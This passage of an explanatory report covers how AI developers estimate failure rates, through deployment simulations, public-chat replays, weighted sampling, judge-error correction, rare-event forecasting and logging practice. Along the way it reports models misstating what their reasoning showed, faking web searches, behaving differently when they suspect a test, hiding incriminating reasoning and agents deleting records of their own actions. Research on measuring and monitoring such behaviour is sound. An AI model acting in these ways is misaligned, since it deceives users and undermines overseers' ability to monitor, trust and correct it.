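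| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting as true what its reasoning indicated was not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Using the browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that false reports about tools would triple. For the last failure in the table, it predicted a large fall, but the real rate more than tripled. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

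A developer may care more about whether a failure will become more or less common than about its exact rate. Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and the difficult prompts predicted the direction of change over three launches, using the nine failures that both methods covered. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation was right in 12 (92%) and the difficult prompts were right in 7 (54%).

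Three of the difficult prompts' six wrong predictions were about extremism. All four models had passed every extremism prompt, so the test predicted no change at each launch, but the production rate rose, fell and rose again from a very low base. Without extremism, simulation would be right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. When smaller changes are also counted, simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the difficult prompts in 16. Simulation is more accurate in both comparisons, but its lead is smaller than 92% to 54%.

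An even simpler forecast is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Simulation was closer than this forecast for 11 of GPT-5.4's 20 failures, but no better on average. It was closer for eight of the 11 failures whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison favours simulation, because a forecast of no change is certain to be wrong by at least that much for those failures, and nobody knows before release which failures they will be.

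Williams and colleagues registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 before its release in March 2026. In April they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts, still without having looked at the outcomes. Later they corrected two mistakes that had favoured their method. The p-value for simulation estimating rates better than the difficult prompts was 0.13 with the original forecasts, 0.006 with the revised ones and 0.047 after the corrections. The advantage of the original forecasts, the only ones made before the release, could be due to chance.

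### A failure nobody was looking for

The simulation forecast what OpenAI calls "calculator hacking" badly for GPT-5.4, but this failure is also its best evidence that replaying conversations can find something new. GPT-5.1 habitually used its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for information. A user who got the right sum would have had little reason to complain, and a journalist little to write about. Yet calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's study.

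Williams and colleagues later simulated GPT-5.1's launch using conversations from GPT-5, and concluded that their automated audit would have found calculator hacking before release. The older conversations contained no calculator hacking, but the audit could still find it because the new model writes new replies to them.

Williams and colleagues audited real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new kinds of failure. If the audit never misses a failure that occurs at least ten times in the sample, as they assumed, any new kind is probably rarer than about three in 100,000 responses. They point out that finding one fairly common failure is limited evidence that the audit would find others.

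Williams and colleagues also investigated why some forecasts were so far off. When they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, the failure rates should have matched those in production. Any gap had to come from the simulation, since neither the model nor the users had changed. Most of the largest errors came from these gaps, and with a perfect simulation the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the gaps were caused by software that differed from what ChatGPT uses, and they have since fixed this.

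Replayed conversations are also harder for a model to recognise as tests. This matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will have a misleadingly low failure rate. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests. The giveaways in the conventional tests were mostly obvious, such as exam-style questions or instructions to produce a file called solution.py.

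GPT-5.2 reasoned about how others were overseeing it in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.08% of simulated ones, compared with 62% of tests for scheming. Simulated conversations may lose some of this advantage as models improve. When OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, the model voiced suspicion of being tested 9.6% of the time, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor.

### What replaying leaves out

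OpenAI drew its random sample only from ChatGPT users who let it use their data to improve its models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts on ChatGPT Enterprise, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files. People may choose a temporary chat because the subject is sensitive, so ChatGPT could fail at a different rate in the excluded conversations.

If the excluded conversations made up 30% of the total and failed three times as often as the rest, the overall failure rate would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 times the measured rate. Checking the forecast after release would not reveal this gap, because OpenAI excluded the same conversations from the check.

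Errors by the graders can go unnoticed for the same reason. If a grader misses half of all failures both before and after release, the forecast can match the outcome perfectly while both are half the true rate. Some failures, such as when a model presents as true something it had indicated was not, are difficult to detect without reading the model's reasoning. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Fewer flags could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that its reasoning reveals less.

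More capable models, new tools and world events also lead users to make new kinds of requests, which old conversations don't contain. Williams and colleagues found that failure rates often changed more during one model's deployment than from that model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its models' instructions during that time. They suggest using the most recent conversations available.

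The method replaces only one reply, so it doesn't show how the user and the new model would continue the conversation. In early experiments, simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates. But one new reply at the end of an old conversation is a weak test of harm that builds up over thousands of messages, as in the reported suicides.

Replaying an agent's work is difficult because a coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one task, and the files and websites it used may have changed since. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could also cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another AI model imitate the tools' responses, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees.

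An AI judge then compared pairs of real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one in each. It chose wrongly 11.6% of the time when the simulation was basic. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model could consult the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only versions of online services. The sessions all came from OpenAI's own staff, whose work may differ from that of outside customers.

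### A test with public conversations

OpenAI's researchers ran the simulation on its private data and graded it with the company's own model. Outsiders can't repeat that work, but they can replay public conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected a million of these in a dataset called WildChat by offering people free access to ChatGPT if they agreed to share their chats anonymously.

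Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each rewrite the last reply in 100,000 WildChat conversations. Failure rates predicted from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

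In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of failure. They found that 95% of predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is too imprecise for anyone who needs an exact figure. But some failures were thousands of times as common as others, so WildChat could still help separate common failures from rare ones. GPT-5.1 even showed calculator hacking on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one.

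The predictions were much worse for failures connected with agents' work, such as misstating tool results, with errors about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat dates from April 2023 to May 2024, when people mostly used ChatGPT for short exchanges. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting. Outside researchers would also lack the models' private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for dishonesty and similar failures rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0.

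Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which don't share private data with one another. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 flag any behaviour it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool developed at Anthropic that generates high-stakes situations, such as opportunities to deceive people or escape oversight. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of these eleven models in the same order.

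Such close agreement is surprising, because the prompts have so little in common. One possible explanation is that models that behave well in everyday chats also behave well when the stakes are high. Another is that Petri's overall scores depend largely on everyday failures such as hallucination, in which case a good score would be weak evidence about rare, severe ones. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which is right. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

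### Why severe, rare failures need their own tests

OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure failures that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 10% chance of including it.

A failure that rare can still matter more than a common one. In the earlier example, the dull failure did 200 units of harm per 10,000 uses. A failure that happens once in ten million uses does more harm overall if each case does more than 200,000 units. A team that relied only on replayed conversations would probably never see the rare failure.

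The team could instead deliberately put the model in the dangerous situation many times. This would show whether the model is likely to fail if the situation arises, but, like an attack success rate, it would not measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. Statistical methods can estimate the frequency of some failures too rare to appear in a sample. Williams and colleagues caution that even these methods may not be enough when a new ability creates a danger that older conversations do little to bring out.

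GPT-6 Astra has such an ability. OpenAI says it can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI also says it is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Conversations with weaker models are unlikely to show how Astra would use that ability. OpenAI replayed internal coding tasks with Astra before release, but it also ran new rounds of automated red teaming.

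## Sampling methods that estimate the failure rate

A failure rate estimated from a random sample of real uses does not depend on which failures people remember, because a dull failure is as likely to be sampled as a vivid one. When failures are rare, reviewers must check many randomly chosen cases to find a few, but statisticians have ways to find more failures without biasing the estimate.

### Simple random samples

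If reviewers pick n uses at random and find k failures, the estimated failure rate p is k/n. A rough 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Twenty failures in 2,000 conversations give an estimate of 1%, with an interval from about 0.6% to 1.4%.

The usual confidence interval formula doesn't work when reviewers find no failures, because the interval then has zero width. Reviewers can instead work out which failure rates would make that result unlikely. If each of n uses fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n uses without a failure is therefore about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

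In a computer security example from *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to compare secret tokens in a way that doesn't leak information through timing. They counted an ordinary comparison as a failure. The model typically produced no failures in 2,000 runs before the training and none in 2,000 runs after it. The upper limit on the failure rate was therefore about 0.15% for both versions, so these runs couldn't show whether the training had helped. It took a few hundred thousand runs to confirm that it had.

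Rarer failures require larger samples because precision depends mainly on how many failures reviewers find. To get a standard error of a tenth of the failure rate, they need to find about 100 failures. That means reviewing 10,000 uses if the rate is 1%. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that a rate of one in 100,000 would require about ten million.

A larger sample does not correct for biased selection. In *You Get What You Sample*, a study of website security, Zhang, Yang and Pellegrino (2026) found that researchers usually test only the most popular sites. Estimates from those sites could differ from the true figure for the full list by up to 10.6 percentage points, and testing more of the top sites did not remove the bias. Random samples stayed close to the true figure, but those drawn from a popularity ranking were still up to 19.6 points away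 from the estimate for a much broader archive of the web. An AI developer would risk the same biases in its failure rate estimate if it reviewed only the most discussed conversations, or sampled randomly from logs that left out many of its users.

### Looking hardest where failures are likely

In stratified sampling, reviewers divide uses into groups, called strata, and take a random sample from each. In importance sampling, they give each use its own chance of selection, for example in proportion to a risk score. With either method, they can sample suspicious uses more heavily and then correct the estimated failure rate by weighting each sampled use by the inverse of its chance of selection.

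Suppose an automatic filter flags 1% of a million conversations. Failures make up 30% of the flagged conversations and 0.1% of the rest. Reviewers check 500 flagged conversations and 5,000 unflagged ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 10,000 | 990,000 |
| Reviewed | 500 | 5,000 |
| Inclusion probability | 1 in 20 | 1 in 198 |
| Failures found, on average | 150 | 5 |
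| Failures each one stands for | 20 | 198 |
| Estimated failures | 3,000 | 990 |

The reviewers find about 155 failures in 5,500 conversations, a raw rate of 2.8%. The weighted estimate is 3,990 failures in a million conversations, or 0.4%, which is correct. Memory also over-samples conspicuous failures, but nobody knows how likely a given conversation is to be remembered, so users can't correct their impressions by weighting them.

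The 95% interval for the weighted estimate runs from about 0.30% to 0.49%. The unflagged conversations contain a quarter of the failures but contribute 82% of the variance. Reviewers found five failures there but could easily have found two or eight, which would have changed the estimate to 0.34% or 0.46%. If they had reviewed no unflagged conversations, no weighting could have accounted for the 990 failures among them.

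A simple random sample would need about 16,700 conversations to be as precise as these 5,500. But finding more failures doesn't always improve the estimate. If the reviewers checked 2,750 flagged and 2,750 unflagged conversations, they would find about 828 failures instead of 155. The margin of error would still grow from 0.10 to 0.12 percentage points, because they would check fewer unflagged conversations.

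Pinterest has used this approach every day for over a year to estimate what share of views go to content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company selects posts with a probability that depends on their views and a risk score, has a language model label them, and weights the results. Across three policy areas, samples that used the risk score contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples based on views alone. The estimated share of violating views correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports, which suggests that reports are a poor measure of how common violations are.

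Reviewers can rely too heavily on a risk score. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, sampling by the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Raising the score to the fourth power concentrated the sample on the riskiest posts and made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with the original score. Violations with low scores then rarely entered the sample, but each one that did had a very large weight. A less accurate score also widened the interval by up to 63% but did not bias the estimate.

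Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested a combination of the two methods in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (January 2026). They divided cases into strata and, within each stratum, were more likely to sample cases that the system's scores suggested it might have got wrong. The gains below compare the mean squared error of the estimates with that of simple random sampling. A gain of 9 means that random sampling would need about nine times as many labels to reach the same error.

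| What the system classified | Error rate | Gain from stratified importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Images of handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1.0% | 9.0 to 9.3 |
| Proprietary data | 0.4% | 4.5 to 6.3 |
| Digits, from a smaller dataset | 3.8% | 2.2 to 2.5 |
| Breast cancer cases | 2.5% | 1.7 |
| Photographs (CIFAR10) | 18.8% | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Credit defaults | 18.9% | 1.4 |

The combination was not always best. On the smaller digits dataset with 80 labels, importance sampling alone had a gain of 3.4, compared with 2.2 for the combination. On MNIST, a method that updated its sampling as labels came in had a gain of 12.8. All six systems were conventional classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of categories, rather than language models. A chatbot's failures may be harder to predict from its own scores, so these methods may not produce similar gains for chatbots.

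Kim and colleagues tested language models on school maths problems in which they varied the names and numbers. Failures clustered heavily. In one problem, about 82% of the errors by a version of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7. By learning where failures clustered and sampling there more often, the researchers reduced the number of runs needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of up to 156, though in another case the factor was only 3.7. On one problem, two models that were both more than 99.9% accurate had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%. The researchers knew how likely every version of each problem was because they had written the templates, but nobody knows how likely every possible input is in production traffic.

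### Making a rare failure common

Some failures appear only when a model answers the same prompt many times. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of several small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times.

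To estimate such probabilities with fewer runs, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely. They sampled answers from the altered model and weighted each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the altered model

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful answer 0.01% of the time and the altered model gives it 20% of the time. The weight is the ratio of the two rates, 0.0005. If 100 of 500 samples from the altered model contain the answer, the estimate is 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%, which matches the original model's rate. Five hundred samples from the original model would probably not have contained the answer. In the experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

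The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the altered model seldom fails in the same way as the original. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that a few enormous weights can then make the estimate unstable. Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries and the altered model gives it only once in 100,000, so the weight is 10. Five hundred samples from the altered model will nearly always contain no such answer, giving an estimate of zero, but a single one would raise the estimate to 2%, 200 times the true rate.

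Researchers have since tried other ways of making failures easier to find. Reichherzer and colleagues reverse the effect of safety training until a failure becomes common, measure its rate, and extrapolate back to the unaltered model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate found by direct measurement. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unaltered and spend more of the sampling budget on half-written answers that seem likely to end in failure.

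These methods estimate how often a model fails on a given prompt, not how often it fails in ordinary use. Methods that compare two versions of a model also require the probability of each word, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far the examples have assumed that reviewers recognise every failure. The formula that Chouldechova and colleagues give for the expected attack success rate allows for a judge's mistakes. Solving it for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

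true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of failures that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of good answers that it passes. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 2% of answers. The corrected failure rate is (0.02 − 0.01) / (0.90 − 0.01), or about 1.1%. Out of 10,000 answers, about 112 would be failures. The judge would flag about 101 of those failures and 99 good answers, for a total of 200.

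When failures are rare, small errors in specificity matter far more than errors in sensitivity, because sensitivity applies only to the roughly 1% of answers that are failures and specificity applies to all the others. If the judge's sensitivity were 80%, the corrected rate would rise only from 1.1% to 1.3%. If its specificity were 98.5% instead of 99%, the corrected rate would fall to about 0.6%, and at 98% it would be zero.

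When failures are common, correcting for a checker's errors may hardly change the estimated rate. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, a 2026 study of add-ons for AI agents, an automatic checker with 82.5% sensitivity and 94.2% specificity flagged 26.1% of the add-ons as vulnerable, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. If only 1% of the add-ons had been vulnerable, the same checker would have flagged about 6.6%.

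Developers usually estimate sensitivity and specificity by having people label some of the answers, which adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, provide an interval that includes it. In large samples, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[f(1 − f)/n + (1 − p)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share of n answers, p is the corrected rate, s is sensitivity and c is specificity. People have labelled m₀ good answers and m₁ failures to check the judge. Suppose the judge in the example scores 100,000 answers, and people label 1,000 good answers and 100 failures. The corrected rate is then 1.1% plus or minus 0.7 percentage points, and about 97% of the variance comes from the estimate of specificity. Labelling more good answers would therefore narrow the interval, while scoring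 another million answers would barely change it.

A judge that flags almost nothing can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that monitored AI agents handling transactions and caught only about 20% of known kinds of defect. If a judge catches a random 20% of failures and flags none of 1,000 answers, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 / (1,000 × 0.2), or 1.5%, instead of 0.3%. If the judge always misses certain kinds of failure, a clean result can't show how common those are.

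Using the same sensitivity and specificity to correct two models' scores can reverse their ranking, because a judge may find one model's mistakes easier to spot. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had an AI judge mark biology answers by two small models. The judge's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.38 for one model and 0.09, barely better than guessing, for the other. In one biology comparison, a shared correction gave a confident but wrong result about which model was more accurate. Labelling some answers from each model would reveal such a difference in the judge's accuracy.

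False alarms are especially damaging in a weighted sample. In the earlier example, a judge with 99% specificity would wrongly label about 50 of the 5,000 sampled unflagged conversations as failures. Each of those 50 represents 198 conversations, so even if the judge caught every real failure, the estimated failure rate would rise from 0.4% to about 1.4%. Dobi and colleagues therefore check the judge on a random part of the same weighted sample, and apply the correction once the judge's false alarm rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

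### Forecasting from near misses

Some failures are too rare to appear in a sample of any practical size. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) forecasts them from the queries that come closest to causing one. It defines a query's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that the model's answer to it shows the behaviour. A query with a p of 0.1% will probably pass an ordinary test, but it still reveals more risk than a query with a p of 0.0001%.

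The method has four steps:

1. Estimate p for each query in the evaluation.
2. Convert each p to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to forecast the highest p among n queries after release.

A straight line means −log p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose one query in 100 has a p of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1%. Then −log p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. Multiplying by 0.75 twice more gives 3.9, so the forecast p for the worst of 100,000 queries is about 2%.

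Jones and colleagues tested this method mainly on older Claude models, using queries that asked for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% were. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the scores.

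The highest p describes only the worst query, so it is not a failure rate. The same line can also forecast the share of queries whose p exceeds a threshold such as 50%. These forecasts were off by a factor of about six or seven on average.

Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of a specific harmful sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses harmful answers worded differently. Angell and colleagues later replaced these measurements with their own estimates of how often any harmful answer appears, and found that the new estimates could predict both average and worst-case risk on new queries.

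Jones and colleagues also assumed that queries after release would resemble those in the evaluation. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examined what happens when the evaluation misses a rare kind of query. A line fitted to the other queries contains no information about the missing kind.

They then tried the method on real prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, and measured the chance that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast was off by a factor of about 60.

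Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst scores follow the line more closely. In a game where users tried to extract a password, this reduced the squared forecasting error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version reduced the squared error by a factor of about three. They trained models of at most 8 billion parameters and tested them on new examples of the kinds of input used in training, so it is unclear whether the forecasts would hold for kinds of input missing from the training data.

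## Logging, feedback and reporting practices

A weighted sample works only if someone recorded how likely each case was to be included. Suppose a team has reviewed 300 conversations and found 60 failures. Reviewers picked 200 of the conversations at random, and 4 of those were failures. The other 100 came from complaints, and 56 of those were failures. From the random cases, the team would estimate a failure rate of about 2%. If nobody recorded where each conversation came from, the team would have only the combined rate of 20%.

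### Records that make a rate recoverable

To recover a failure rate, a developer needs:

- a count of every use, including uses that nobody reviewed;
- successes as well as failures, or a random share of the successes;
- the reason for reviewing each case, such as a random draw, a complaint or an automatic flag;
- the inclusion probability of each case;
- the model version and the date.

These requirements come from survey statistics, and Pinterest's daily estimates of rule-breaking content already depend on such records. Developers often don't need to keep every success. If a system handles 10,000 requests and the developer knows of 50 failures, it could keep those 50 and a random 1% of the other 9,950. Failures would make up about a third of the saved cases, but counting each of the others 100 times gives a failure rate of 0.5%. Reviewers should still check the saved "successes", because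 some may be failures that nobody recognised.

The model version can be hard to record. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) tested AI systems that review scientific papers. Some model names were aliases that providers update without changing the name, and the commercial tools gave no version, so Litvak listed the date of every run. Pooling results from different versions can hide a change in the failure rate. If an old version fails 120 times in 6,000 uses (2%) and its replacement fails 20 times in 4,000 (0.5%), the pooled rate is 1.4%.

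Logs can also have missing entries. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, points out that security techniques can show that nobody altered a log but not that it is complete, since an entry that nobody wrote leaves no gap. Ordinary software faults lose records, and AI agents have sometimes deleted records of their own actions. A trusted counter that numbers every action as it happens reveals most of these losses, unless some actions can bypass it.

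Privacy limits what developers can keep. A developer can delete the text of a conversation and keep only the model version, why the conversation was selected, and the verdict. OpenAI's recent deployment simulation summarised private conversations in aggregate, as rates of flagged replies. But once a developer deletes the text, nobody can check the verdicts or apply a new definition of failure. Withholding very small counts to avoid identifying anyone also hides the rarest failures.

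### Better ways to ask for feedback

A developer can choose conversations at random and ask those users for a rating, instead of waiting for users to press a feedback button. In the earlier example, voluntary ratings made a 2% failure rate look like 17%. Suppose that 60% of the randomly chosen users answer after a failure and 30% after a success. Failures then make up about 3.9% of the answers. This is much closer to the true rate but still almost double it, so the developer should also report how many people did not answer. Random sampling of this kind comes from opinion research, and its advantage for chatbots has so far been shown only by arithmetic, not by experiment.

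Asking users for a rating straight after use leaves less time for good answers to fade from memory. Psychologists study moods and habits in the same way, using a method called experience sampling. The closest test on AI is the labelling experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues. Immediate judgements in that experiment were closer to the truth than later estimates only for the two groups that saw no errors. The experiment was too short for memory to fade much, so immediate ratings may help more after months of use. However, they can't reveal errors that users never notice.

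Randomising the order of responses, a standard precaution in experiments, keeps a rater's tiredness from favouring one model. Suppose a rater catches 80% of failures early in a session and 60% later, and two models both fail 5% of the time. If the rater always reviews one model's responses first, the measured failure rate is 4% for that model and 3% for the other. In random order, both average 3.5%, which makes the comparison fair but is still below the true rate of 5%.

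Raters can also score each kind of flaw separately before giving an overall judgement. *JuICE* (2026), a test of whether AI judges can find cultural mistakes, had two native speakers independently mark the errors in each response and record each error's type, severity (high, medium or low) and an explanation. Two AI judges marked the same responses, partly to find errors that people had missed. An error stayed in the final dataset only if all the human validators agreed on it, which removes false alarms but can also remove real errors.

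Separate scoring is therefore already used in AI evaluation, but whether it makes overall scores more accurate is less clear, because a checklist like the one Hosking and colleagues used may lead raters to overweight the listed flaws.

### Planting known errors

Reviewers can't say how many failures they missed, but a developer can estimate the number by planting failures and counting how many the reviewers catch:

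estimated real failures = real failures found / share of planted failures caught

If reviewers find 40 real failures and catch 80 of 100 planted ones, the estimated total is 40 / 0.8 = 50. This assumes real failures are as easy to find as planted ones. If reviewers catch only half of the real failures, the total is 80.

Litvak tested this method on AI reviewers by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the paper had reported all its measures. A high catch rate may only mean that the planted errors were easy to find, because the systems caught nearly all of Litvak's first set of errors, which were too obvious.

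Litvak considered using the catch rate for each type of error to estimate how common that type is in real papers. If systems catch 10% of a type, the true number would be ten times the number found. The calculation fails for a type that no system catches, because the number found is zero.

Planting errors also doesn't measure false alarms. In Litvak's test, one version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments and caught 66 planted errors, but nobody checked how many of the other comments were right. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) addresses this by giving the systems a clean copy of each paper as well as three copies with planted errors ranging from subtle to blatant. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), people checked all 316 potential mistakes an AI had flagged in 60 papers. The researchers separately planted 90 errors to see how many it missed.

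The catch rate also depends on effort. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs for a single wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it could look up one line of a company's accounts, and all of them when it could look up nine. A developer should therefore give planted errors the same checking time as ordinary work.

The method also works with people. The silent defects in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues were in effect planted errors, and participants fixed 39% of them. But people tend to miss fewer targets when targets are common, so planting many failures would make the catch rate too high and the estimated total too low.

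### Comparing two reviewers

A developer can also estimate missed failures by having two people review the same outputs separately. Suppose one finds 40 failures, the other finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's failures, so presumably found half of all failures. If 30 is half, the total is 60:

estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

The two reviewers found 50 different failures between them, so about 10 remain. Biologists use this calculation, called capture–recapture, to estimate animal populations by marking some animals and counting how many of them turn up in a second catch. *Capture recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates its first use in software inspection to 1992.

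The formula assumes that the reviewers are independent, meaning that the second reviewer is no more likely to find a failure the first one found than one the first one missed. In practice, both tend to find the conspicuous failures and miss the dull ones. Suppose there are 40 conspicuous failures, which each reviewer has a 90% chance of finding, and 60 dull ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each reviewer finds 42 on average, with 33 in common. The formula then gives an estimated total of about 53, when there are really 100. Together the reviewers find 51, so they would think they had found nearly all the failures.

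In tests on real software documents, Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*, also found that the estimates were usually too low, and rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a version of the method that allows for some defects being harder to find than others. In public health, *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three data sources, because checking whether two sources depend on each other requires a third.

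AI judges can be far from independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, but if their errors had been independent, this would be expected on fewer than one item in the whole test. Pooling Litvak's systems raised the number of errors caught from 71 to 93, so those systems overlapped less.

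The estimate can also be too high if reviewers describe the same failure differently and nobody matches the descriptions. If only 10 matches were recognised in the first example instead of 20, the estimate would double to 120. This problem occurs with AI text. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of people marked 176 and 154 errors in the same summaries, with little overlap.

Theodoro used the same idea to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from logs. In 277 test runs of about 330 actions each, two activity logs failed at the same time and lost many of the same records. About 56 actions per run were missing from both logs, and estimates based on those two logs alone were too low by 54 on average. Adding a record of what the agents had changed or sent by the end of each run reduced the average error to less than one action.

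The evidence is less encouraging for judging AI outputs. Theodoro cites a study that used capture–recapture to count labelling errors found by AI judges. Its intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

### Warnings and displays for users

Telling users that an AI makes mistakes can make them more careful without improving their estimates of how often it makes them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to classify 60 images of tissue from imaginary patients, with advice from an AI. The AI was wrong on ten images (16.7%), all of the same type. In the first experiment, each of 175 students read that 20% of the AI's advice was wrong, that 80% was correct, or nothing about its accuracy.

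| What students read | Errors on images where the AI was wrong | Estimated AI error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% wrong | 13% | 27.3% |
| 80% correct | 20% | 35.0% |
| Nothing about accuracy | 29% | 22.3% |

The students who read nothing about accuracy estimated the error rate best but followed wrong advice most often. Those who read either accuracy figure overestimated the error rate, even though both figures were close to the truth.

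In the second experiment, a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes also reduced reliance on wrong advice. Error rates were about 17% for people who saw the warning and 30% for those who did not. In the third experiment, the rates while the AI was on were 32% with the warning and 35% without it, which was not a significant difference. People working without the AI made errors on 4% of the same images. The warning did not significantly change estimates of the AI's error rate in the second experiment, and in the third both groups estimated it at about 20%, which was close to the true rate.

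Labels on individual answers can mislead people if the labels are unreliable. Warren and colleagues added confidence labels, percentages or sources to some of their chatbot screenshots, and assigned high or low confidence regardless of whether the answer was right. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high confidence at 3.77 out of 5, and of those marked low confidence at 3.62. The difference in ratings between right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same size. Once people learned the right answer, the type of indicator no longer affected their trust.

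In eight interviews, Warren and colleagues also found that people interpreted a chatbot's stated confidence differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate, and one thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked its answer. A developer that displays a percentage should therefore explain what it measures.

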